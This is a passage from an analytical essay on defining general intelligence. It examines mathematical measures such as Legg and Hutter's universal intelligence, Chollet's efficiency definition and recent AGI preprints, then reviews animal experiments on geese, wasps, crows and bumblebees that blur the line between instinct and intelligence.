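Suppose that P is 20%, and that widespread disagreement would have a 90% chance of occurring if AGI had arrived but only a 10% chance if it had not. V is then about 0.11, and the disagreement raises the probability of AGI to about 69%. But suppose the concept is so confused that widespread disagreement would have an 80% chance of occurring even without AGI. V is then about 0.89, and the probability rises only to about 22%. The formula therefore doesn't answer the objection, because the result depends almost entirely on how likely widespread disagreement would be without AGI. The psychologists of 1921 disagreed about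 human intelligence when no machine was close to having it, which suggests that such disagreement would be quite likely.

An increase in disagreement would be better evidence than disagreement alone. If people who kept the same definitions had all answered no for the systems of 2015 and then disagreed about those of 2026, the systems would probably explain the change. In practice, more people now use the term, they bring new definitions, and some have money at stake. These changes could increase disagreement even if the machines had stayed the same.

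AI systems have improved since 2015, and anyone can see this from what the systems do, without counting arguments about a word. When disagreement does come from this improvement, it shows that machines have reached part of the cloud, but not that they will soon satisfy the stricter definitions. The commenter who raised the Second Coming used "AGI" for AI that builds Dyson spheres, vast structures that would collect most of a star's light, and pointed out that other people's arguments over the term gave no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon. In the worked example, the language model is borderline because it meets three criteria, but we can't tell from this how long engineers will need to make it meet a fourth.

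## Mathematical measures of intelligence

In the worked example, whether the bumblebee or the language model ranked higher depended on the weight given to each criterion. A mathematical measure would settle such rankings if its weights did not depend on the user's opinions. Legg and Hutter tried to derive the weights from the theory of computation. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula.

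### A sum over every environment

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and an agent that keeps count can discover this and switch to guessing two.

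The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so winning at chess and solving a puzzle both fit. An agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up the results for every environment μ in a set E. The other symbols are as follows:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
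- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer program could specify and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
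- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's total score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 1 bit has a weight of 1/2 and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights cannot all be equal, because E is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Countless unequal weightings are still possible, and Legg and Hutter chose theirs using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable.

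They point out that intelligence tests already reward this principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. If a measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will tend to score better.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does seem to be a weak justification, because the way intelligence tests are marked shows that people consider it intelligent to prefer simple patterns, but not that the environments an agent will meet tend to be simple.

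Adding up scores across many environments reduces the role of luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Saying yes wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice given what the player knew, and it wins money in the simpler environments where the stranger never shoots.

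Legg and Hutter applied the formula to several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it can only play chess. It scores below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

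Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might score nearly as well. So the formula does not guarantee a high score even for a person, the clearest example of intelligence.

No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the value but never finish, which they concede makes a practical test difficult to build. *Universal Intelligence* suggests estimating the score by testing an agent in randomly generated environments.

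Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against their definition, which they compared to the definition of randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They argued that it is better to define the concept properly and accept that tests for it are imperfect. This is a good reply to Boring's view that intelligence is what the tests test, but it requires the formula to identify a single quantity for the tests to approximate.

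### Two machines, two rankings

The reference machine makes this doubtful. It works like a programming language, and a task that takes a long program in one language may take a single command in another. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A is perfect in the maze and useless at cards, and agent B is the reverse. On one reference machine, the maze has a complexity of 1 and the card game 4, while on another these values are swapped.

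| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Second | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/2 |

Agent A is eight times as intelligent as agent B on the first machine and one eighth as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed.

For many purposes mathematicians can ignore the choice of machine. Any universal machine can run a translator for another machine's programs, so switching machines changes complexities by no more than the length of a translator. An extra 100 bits hardly matter to a string whose complexity is a million bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula complexity appears in an exponent, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the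 machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how bad this can get. They used a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less. Each AIXI in their results is the best possible agent for the weights of some particular machine. For any margin, however small:

- Whichever machine the scoring uses, there is an AIXI built for another machine that scores within that margin of the lowest possible score.
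- For any AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores within that margin of 0, although the best agents score within that margin of 1.
- For any agent that a computer could run, there is a machine on which it scores within that margin of the highest possible score. This includes an agent that does nothing.

They also proved that if only a fixed number of steps matter, there is a machine on which every agent gets the same score.

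The first and third results rely on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it never gets any reward again. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. They choose a machine on which this environment has an extremely short program, and therefore a very large weight. An AIXI built for that machine will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from following it. Because it doesn't depart from the policy, it never learns that doing so wouldn't actually end its reward.

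If the choice of machine is unrestricted, even a thermostat can score higher than a person. Suppose the thermostat's first signal is "off" and the person's is "on". One environment gives full reward forever to any agent that starts with "off", and nothing to any agent that starts with "on". On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, the thermostat scores more than 0.999 and the person less than 0.001.

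In the worked example, the orangutan outscored the bumblebee whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments. If one agent does better than another in some environment, it does worse in a different one, because for any difference in their behaviour, some environment gives the second agent more reward.

### Restricting the choice of machine

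An obvious reply is that nobody would use such a machine. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple machines, such as those with few internal states and symbols. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and the order of the simple agents they considered was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. If a person scores higher than a thermostat on every natural machine, a supervaluationist could treat each machine as a precisification and call the person more intelligent without choosing between them. But Legg and Hutter did not prove that their expectation was correct, and "natural" is itself vague.

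Another proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some ordinary one. Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the ordinary machine. By their own figures, the requirement could also admit a rigged machine. A machine rigged so that an agent would abandon the favoured policy only if it expected a reward below 0.001 needs just 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

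Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine. He imagined machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translator programs more likely. He looked for a stable distribution that would show which machines were most natural, but no such distribution exists.

Someone could also choose a machine on which the environments that matter to people have short programs. This is a reasonable explication, and it would probably rank the person above the thermostat. But the person would score higher partly because someone had decided which environments matter, a decision the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

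### Intelligence as efficient learning

An agent can also score well on this measure without working anything out. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the top score by following a table of what AIXI would do in its first steps, if the table is long enough that later rewards count for almost nothing. Such an agent closely resembles Block's machine, which looks up every reply. Legg and Hutter accept this because they do not care whether an agent's internal workings look intelligent.

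François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, did not accept it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone shows little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In schematic form,

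intelligence = average over tasks of [ weight × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training examples do not determine. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started the task. Experience is the relevant information the system picked up while learning, measured on the same scale. The full formula also specifies the skill level the system must reach on each task.

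Suppose a new card game has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, because the simplest strategy that wins every practice game supplies only 40% of what a player needs later. One system starts with priors of 0.1 and gains 0.3 from practice, so it scores 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Another has the entire strategy built in, so its priors are 1, it needs no practice, and it scores 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. The two systems play equally well, but the first is two and a half times as intelligent at this task.

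A system gets no credit for a built-in ability, because its developer, or evolution, found the solution. The ability increases the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator. (In this schematic form the second system still scores above zero, because the game's difficulty does not depend on who is playing.) The turtle hatchling's crawl to the sea comes almost entirely from priors. Chollet's definition therefore uses the contrast between inherited and learned behaviour, which Coelho Mollo deliberately left out.

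The formula also makes it less important whether a language model's pretraining is more like an education or an inheritance. Whatever the training contributed to solving a new puzzle goes into the denominator, either as experience or as a prior. But calculating the score requires knowing how much of the solution the weights already contained, and nobody knows how to measure that reliably.

Somebody still has to decide which tasks to include, how much each one counts and how much skill is enough, and Chollet did not claim otherwise. He defined all the shares in terms of the shortest programs that solve a task, so the exact values are uncomputable and depend on a reference machine, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. He argued that a useful test should compare machines with people on the kinds of tasks people do, and assume only basic knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early,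 such as that objects persist and can be counted. He designed the ARC puzzles on that principle.

### Memorising and knowing

A preprint released in April 2026 tries to distinguish memorising from general ability using only a system's size and what it can produce. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence density as

I = log N / C

Here C is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can give. Outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to predict another. The logarithm is base 2.

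Choi illustrates this with multiplication. A table of all products of two single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table for two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries, and even at 7 bits each its density is about 0.0002. (The preprint gives 0.00005, which does not follow from its figures.) But the rules of long multiplication take about 800 bits and work for numbers of any length. Their density is about 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and rises without limit as the numbers get longer.

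Choi defines a system as memorising if its description has to grow with the number of its outputs, and as knowing a domain if its description stays the same size while its outputs increase without limit. This definition correctly classes Block's machine as memorising. A table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have a density of around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

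However, simple programs meet this definition much too easily. The preprint puts the rules for multiplication in the same category as a human brain, since it counts both as knowing their domains. For long enough numbers, the rules would also have the higher density, because describing the brain takes roughly 10¹⁴ bits. Choi regards low density as a consequence of breadth and judges a system by whether its density grows without limit. A routine from a pocket calculator passes that test, though most people would regard it as clearly not intelligent.

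A program that copies its input seems to pass too. It takes only a few bits to describe, it can produce as many different outputs as there are inputs, and the copy of one random text does not help to predict the copy of another. Choi leaves correctness to the domain instead of including it in the definition of density, but including it would not exclude the program, which copies perfectly. Ng's definition had the same problem with the photocopier. The preprint also classifies language models as knowing because their size is fixed while their possible outputs are not. That may be true, but the copying program satisfies the same condition.

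### What no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Each of these measures needs somebody to choose the tasks or their weights. In one sense, this choice is unavoidable. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, show that if every possible problem counts equally, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not yet seen.

Suppose a forecaster sees whether three days were wet or dry and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. Any three days can be followed by a wet day or a dry one, so every rule for predicting the fourth day, whether "the same as yesterday" or "the opposite of yesterday", is right in 8 of the 16 records.

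But counting all 16 records equally means assuming that the past gives no information about the future. If records in which the fourth day matches the third are three times as likely as the others, predicting "the same as yesterday" is right 75% of the time. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the theorems because it does not weight environments equally.

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that beats all others when every conceivable problem counts equally, but they don't rule out general intelligence in the senses people normally care about. A person can be better than a thermostat at every task anyone will ever set, even if the thermostat would do better in some imaginary world. Anyone who uses the theorems to argue that no machine could have general intelligence must also deny that people have it.

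### AGI relative to a choice of tasks

The January preprint *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The agent must meet nine conditions, which include succeeding on most tasks, adapting to new ones, benefiting from earlier experience, and coping with small changes.

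The agent must also judge its own chances of success accurately and keep to any constraints that apply. These conditions would exclude some clear cases of intelligence. Many people are overconfident, and a brilliant criminal breaks the constraints, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

Majumdar's main conclusion is sound but modest. An agent may succeed at one task and fail at another, so it can pass under a task distribution that favours the first and fail under one that favours the second. An agent therefore does well under every distribution only if it does well on every task. Some of the paper's more striking results do not hold as stated.

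A small enough change in the distribution of tasks cannot push an agent over the failure rate that the definition of AGI tolerates, unless the agent is already at that limit. One theorem supposedly shows that an arbitrarily small change can make an agent lose its AGI status as long as there is any task it fails, but the proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and the agent fails on 4%. Shifting up to 6 percentage points of probability cannot raise its failure rate above 10%, so the agent still passes that condition.

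The proof of another theorem, on robustness to altered tasks, works only if the robustness condition permits no harm to performance on any share of tasks above zero. According to the theorem, an agent fails the condition if an alteration harms its performance on any such share. But the condition allows some harm. For example, if it permits harm on 5% of tasks and the alteration harms performance on 1%, the agent passes.

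In the preprint, Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI, and therefore that no agent could certify itself. This argument relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, from code alone, any non-trivial question about what programs compute. But the theorem covers all programs, including ones that may run forever, whereas Majumdar considers only agents that keep within a budget. If there were finitely many tasks and every run had to stop within a fixed time, a tester could run the agent on all of them. Even where Rice's theorem applies, someone might still prove whether a particular agent is an AGI, because the theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about every agent.

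Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks and how to score them. This is too strong as a claim about ordinary speech, where people call a man tall without saying whom they are comparing him with, and listeners usually understand. A machine that passed under every reasonable choice of tasks, scoring and budget would be an AGI whichever choice the speaker had in mind. But if it passed under only some of them, two forecasters who had both predicted AGI by 2030 could see the same machine arrive and disagree about whether they had been right.

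## What animal experiments did to the division

Chollet's formula counts only what a system adds to the knowledge it started with, so anyone using it has to find out what was built in. Biologists have been trying to do the same for animals for more than a century. They first tested behaviour that nearly everyone attributed to instinct, and later behaviour that nearly everyone attributed to intelligence, and most of these cases looked less clear after the experiments.

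### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts the underside of her bill on the far side of the egg and rolls it back in. In a study published in 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen found that if they took the egg away once the goose had begun, she kept drawing her bill towards the nest as though the egg were still there. Müller notes in *The Foundations of Cognition* that geese will also retrieve a surprising variety of other objects.

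This fitted Lorenz's idea of instinct. According to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, he held that instinctive behaviour is rigid, that experience does not make it more flexible, and that intelligent behaviour does not evolve from it.

As the goose pulls, she also moves her bill from side to side to keep the egg from rolling off course. Lorenz and Tinbergen found that these sideways movements stopped when the egg was gone or when she was rolling a cylinder that ran straight. They concluded that the goose combines a fixed pull with steering that depends on what she feels against her bill. So the standard example of a rigid instinct had a flexible part from the start, and nobody supposed that the goose had learned this steering.

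Even the pull may depend on feedback. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, models the goose as a control system, which compares what it senses with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does the same, and if its thermometer stuck at a low reading, the heating would stay on. The simulated goose likewise keeps pulling when the egg disappears. Taking away the egg therefore cannot distinguish a movement that never used feedback from one that has just lost it, though the simulation doesn't show that real geese work this way.

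### The wasp that repeated herself

A female digger wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in for a moment, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while she was inside. She fetched it back to the entrance and went down alone again. He did this forty times to the same wasp, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

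The story became a favourite example of mindless behaviour. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, checked the sources and found that Fabre's own results were mixed. At a second colony of the same species, the first wasp he tested gave up the routine after he had moved the cricket two or three times, and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day he tried a third colony, where the wasps repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that gave up the routine were a minority, but did not explain why.

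People dropped the exceptions as they retold the story. In 1931 H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described the forty trials and left out Fabre's second colony, but added that an American wasp tested by George and Elizabeth Peckham had broken the routine. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge left out both the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. He compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter borrowed Wooldridge's passage and coined "sphexish" for such behaviour, after *Sphex*, the wasp's genus. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example for thirty years.

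Meanwhile, biologists had kept repeating the test:

| Observer | Wasps | Visits repeated when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | Yellow-winged digger wasps | 40 by one wasp, with no change |
| Fabre, second colony | Same species | Two or three by the first wasp, varying among the others |
| The Peckhams | One American digger wasp | Four, four and seven on different days |
| Baerends (1941) | A species that hunts caterpillars | Up to 20 |
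| Teschner (1959) | A related species | No more than three or four |
| Brockmann (1985) | 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species | All 15 by 12 wasps, fewer by the rest |

Jane Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She put the prey in 15 different places, 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested 14 wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five broke the routine.

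The twelve persistent wasps are evidence of rigidity, although some might have changed their behaviour on the twentieth move. But repeating the visit isn't necessarily a mistake. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, so they can't skip it without learning another way to turn. He also watched a wasp whose caterpillar kept sliding down a steep slope. After six failures, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, held it above the hole with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

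The test also covers a very small part of what these wasps do, so someone who knew only about the cricket would greatly underestimate their flexibility. Gerard Baerends and his wife replaced natural burrows with plaster ones so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. They found that a wasp looks after several nests at once, checks each one, and adjusts how many caterpillars she brings based on what she found there, sometimes a day later.

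Keijzer suggests two reasons why the simpler story lasted. It was useful both to people who thought human minds were nothing like insects' and to people who thought human minds were mechanisms too. It also shows an animal completely under an experimenter's control, and people stop seeing such an animal as an agent. The second reason agrees with Turing's remark about predictable behaviour.

Nothing in these tests suggests that wasps learn from one another how to stock a nest. The behaviour still looks inherited, but it's no longer a clear case of rigidity, because wasps of the same species differ in how soon they change what they do. Lorenz's claim that instincts are both inherited and rigid therefore needs separate evidence for each trait.

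### Rearing an animal without the experience

Moving a cricket tests how flexible a behaviour is. To find out whether an animal learned a behaviour, biologists use a deprivation experiment. They rear the animal without the experience that might have taught it the behaviour, then give it a chance to show the behaviour. If it behaves normally, it did not need that experience. In 1939, J. Grohmann reported rearing young pigeons in tubes too narrow for them to move their wings. When he released them, they flew about as well as pigeons of the same age that had flapped in the nest.

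Lorenz took results like this to show that a behaviour was innate. The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman criticised that inference in 1953, in "A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior". He argued that no experimenter can deprive an animal of all experience. An animal reared alone still feels its own body, moves about, eats and responds to light and temperature, and any of these could contribute to the behaviour. He therefore asked "From what is the animal isolated?" rather than whether it was isolated.

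Lehrman's examples included rats, which build nests without seeing another rat do it. Bernard Riess reared rats in cages with nothing they could pick up or carry, and even their food was powdered. When he later gave them nesting material, they moved it around but did not build nests. Lehrman concluded that ordinary handling of objects helps nest-building develop, even though it does not resemble being taught to build.

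Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt replied that Riess had tested his rats in an unfamiliar cage, where a rat explores before it does anything else. He found that inexperienced rats could build nests when he tested them in their home cages. So a deprivation experiment can mislead in both directions. A behaviour may appear because of an experience the experimenter didn't think to remove, or fail to appear because the animal is frightened or unwell.

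Lehrman also objected that calling a behaviour innate tends to end the investigation at the point where researchers should ask how it develops. Many biologists came to agree, at least in part. According to *Comparative Psychology*, they began to use "innate" for whatever an animal already shows when observations begin, without any apparent chance to have learned it, and in that sense the word "merely sets a problem".

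Lorenz later gave a better defence of the deprivation experiment, based on his definition of innateness as information that comes from the genes. Suppose a male stickleback grows up without seeing another fish, then attacks a dummy with a red belly, the colour of a rival male. He needed food, water and light to develop, but nothing in them indicated that rivals are red. So the experiment shows something about where the information came from, even though it doesn't exclude every kind of experience. This answers much of Lehrman's objection, if the experimenter can tell which experiences contain relevant information.

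The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb showed how hard it can be to deprive an animal of all relevant experience. A mallard duckling hatched in an incubator has never heard its mother, yet it will approach a loudspeaker playing a mallard hen's call rather than one playing a chicken's. The preference would therefore count as instinct in the usual deprivation experiment. But ducklings begin to peep a few days before they hatch, and even one alone in an incubator can hear itself.

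Gottlieb surgically muted duck embryos inside the egg and kept each one where it could not hear others. After hatching, these ducklings did not reliably prefer the mallard call to the chicken call. In further experiments, he found that playing muted embryos recorded peeping at about four notes a second, close to the tempo of the mallard hen's call, preserved the preference, while playing it at about half that speed did not.

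Nobody had taught these ducklings their mother's call, and in nature almost every duckling gets the experience it needs by hearing its own peeping. Whether the preference counts as unlearned depends on whether hearing oneself peep counts as learning. Lorenz could say that the genes still supply the information indirectly, since they help build the voice the duckling hears. Lehrman could say that the word "innate" had led people to overlook this indirect route. Both would be right, but Gottlieb's result is more informative than either answer because it shows which sounds matter and at what speed.

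### A crow and a piece of wire

The New Caledonian crow was for some years one of the best examples of intelligence outside humans. In 2002 Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, reported an experiment with two captive birds. The crows had to choose between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of meat from the bottom of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial the male carried off the hooked wire. The female, Betty, bent the straight wire and used it to pull up the bucket.

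The researchers then offered only straight wire. In seven of the 17 trials, a bird dropped the wire irretrievably into the pipe. In the other ten, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the wire still straight. Betty usually tried the straight wire first. Then she wedged one end in sticky tape, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. As far as anyone knew, her only experience with bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier.

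Betty's hook-bending seemed to be a new solution to a new problem. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a later study of cockatoos, calls it one of the most important textbook examples of its kind. The paper also mentions that children given the same task failed up to the age of five, and that most succeeded only at eight. Nobody concludes that a six-year-old who fails lacks intelligence, so failure is weak evidence of a lack of it. Betty's success seemed to be strong evidence of intelligence, because it was hard to see how she could have bent the hook without it.

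The first complication came from hand-reared birds. "Tool manufacture by naive juvenile crows" (2005), by Ben Kenward and colleagues, described four young New Caledonian crows that had never met an adult of their species. People regularly showed two of them how to get food out of crevices with twigs and never showed the other two, but all four learned to do it. "Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use" cites this work among the evidence that crows can acquire such skills without copying. The experiment suggests that the crows inherit a strong tendency to pick up twigs and poke them into holes, though the skill may still require practice, since the birds had plenty of time to handle twigs.

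That tendency does not extend to every tool. In parts of New Caledonia, crows cut stepped tools from the stiff leaves of pandanus trees. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, a 2025 review, captive adults that were skilled with sticks but had never made stepped tools did not start making them when researchers gave them the leaves. Wild juveniles watch their parents closely and take a year or more to make the tools as well as adults do.

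Kenward's birds had used twigs, which left Betty's wire bending unexplained until Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) published *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*. They gave 18 wild-caught crows the plants from which these birds make hooked tools, and logs with food in drilled holes. The crows made 85 hooked tools by trimming a fork in the branch, as observers had seen before, but ten of the birds also bent the shaft. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled. One wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with the wire.

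A plant stem springs back unless the bird bends it well past the shape it wants, so the bending is not just a side effect of handling the stem. The same vigorous bending makes a pronounced hook in soft wire. Betty had been caught in the wild as a juvenile, so she might already have had the habit. Rutz and colleagues noted that this does not rule out some understanding on her part, but it means she could have succeeded without it.

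A calculation with invented figures shows how much weaker Betty's behaviour became as evidence. Suppose that in 2002 someone thought it equally likely that Betty did or did not understand what a hook does. They also thought that a crow with this understanding would have an 80% chance of behaving as she did, and a crow without it only 10%. Her success would then raise the probability that she understood from 50% to 89%. Learning that wild crows bend sticks anyway might raise the chance for a crow without understanding from 10% to 60%. The same success would then raise the probability that Betty understood from 50% to only 57%.

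Some of the evidence for Betty's intelligence still stands. *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006) reports that she soon found new ways to bend strips of aluminium, and that when a task needed a bent strip made straighter, she altered it appropriately in four trials out of five. A fixed habit of bending things would not produce that. Yet Weir, who ran these experiments for his doctorate, wrote that it was unclear whether she fully understood the task.

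The birds that Rutz and colleagues tested had grown up in the wild and could have learned to bend sticks by practice or by watching others, so the results don't show that Betty's bending was instinct. Eight of the 18 birds didn't bend sticks during the experiment. The results do make it likely that the action was not new to Betty, although the material was. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* counts making an old kind of tool from a new material as innovation, but also describes an innovation as lying outside an animal's habitual repertoire. Betty's hooks seem to qualify because of their material, but bending may already have been part of her habitual repertoire.

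### Bumblebees and balls

Insects have moved in the other direction. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* describes how scientists long treated the behaviour of social insects as a limited set of preprogrammed responses. Scientists have also known for decades that bees learn well, but most of what bees had learned in laboratories resembled finding flowers. Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, gave bees a less familiar task, in which a bee had to roll a ball about its own size into the centre of a platform to get sugar solution.

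In one experiment, researchers placed three yellow balls at different distances from the centre of a platform. Some bees watched a trained bee roll in the farthest ball, the only one not glued down. Others saw the ball move by itself, pulled by a magnet under the platform. A third group found a ball already in the centre with the reward. Each bee was then tested alone with all three balls loose. Bees that had watched another bee succeeded in 99% of trials, those that had seen the ball move by itself in 78%, and those that had found it already in the centre in 34%, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2017).

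Loukola and colleagues report that in most successful trials, the bees rolled the ball nearest the centre, not the one they had seen move. In another test, they used the nearest ball even when it was black. So they had learned something like "a ball in the centre brings sugar" and applied it in the way that took least effort, rather than just returning to where they had seen another bee at work. This behaviour is flexible, but it doesn't require a bee to compare the three routes in advance, since it might just use the first ball it meets.

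Like Betty, the bees may already have had the movement. In Milius (2017), *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, the bee researcher Dave Goulson notes that bumblebees drag nest material backwards and sometimes remove fat, nearly round grubs from the nest in a similar way. The psychologist Bennett Galef wanted to know how untrained bees react to a ball. Later experiments showed that bees often roll balls without a reward, apparently in play.

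In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a harder task. The bees had to push a blue tab aside, with no reward, before they could push a red tab that uncovered sugar. Three colonies had access to such boxes for 36 to 72 hours in total and never opened one. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. But when 15 untrained bees each foraged beside a demonstrator for up to about 13 hours, five learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step.

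Those five bees learned from others a procedure that they would probably never have worked out alone. People do this constantly, and some researchers had thought that only people could. The result complicates any definition that treats intelligence as finding one's own solution, because an animal that can't invent a procedure may still be able to learn it from another. The claim that bees could never invent this procedure is less secure, since it rests on three colonies.

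A study published in *Science* in June 2026 tested bumblebees without a demonstrator. It adapted an experiment by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, whose chimpanzees moved boxes under fruit that hung out of reach and climbed up to get it. *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) describes how the researchers first taught bees that a blue ring on the floor meant food and that a ball was harmless and could move. They then moved the ring to the ceiling of a chamber where a bee could neither hover below it nor reach it from the floor. Many bees rolled the ball under the ring and climbed onto it.

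Olli Loukola, who led both ball studies, says in *Make a beeline for it* (2026) that the experiments were designed to exclude accidental success, play, trial and error, and direct guidance by sight. Play matters most because a bee that likes rolling balls will sometimes leave one in a useful place. He told Scientific American, in *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, that the team wanted an unnatural task because it was interested in flexibility rather than instincts. An unnatural task doesn't fully separate the two, because rolling the ball may be an old action that is new only in its use as a step in solving the task.

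In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach with the box some distance away, the birds pushed the box under it and climbed up. Pigeons that had learned only one of the two behaviours failed. The bees' success is more impressive because they had much less preparation; nobody trained them to push a ball towards anything. Still, both experiments suggest looking for the behaviours an animal already has before asking how it combined them.

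Bees also differ from one another, like Fabre's wasps. In a preprint, *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues (2026) recorded how individual bees foraged on simple flowers, then timed how long they took to get nectar from artificial flowers of unfamiliar shapes. The bees with stricter routines were worse at the new problem. So the same colony may contain both flexible and rigid bees.

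### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

When two explanations fit an animal's behaviour, many researchers prefer the one that credits the animal with the lower mental ability. Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon, after Lloyd Morgan, who wrote in 1894 that nobody should attribute an action to a higher mental ability if a lower one could account for it.

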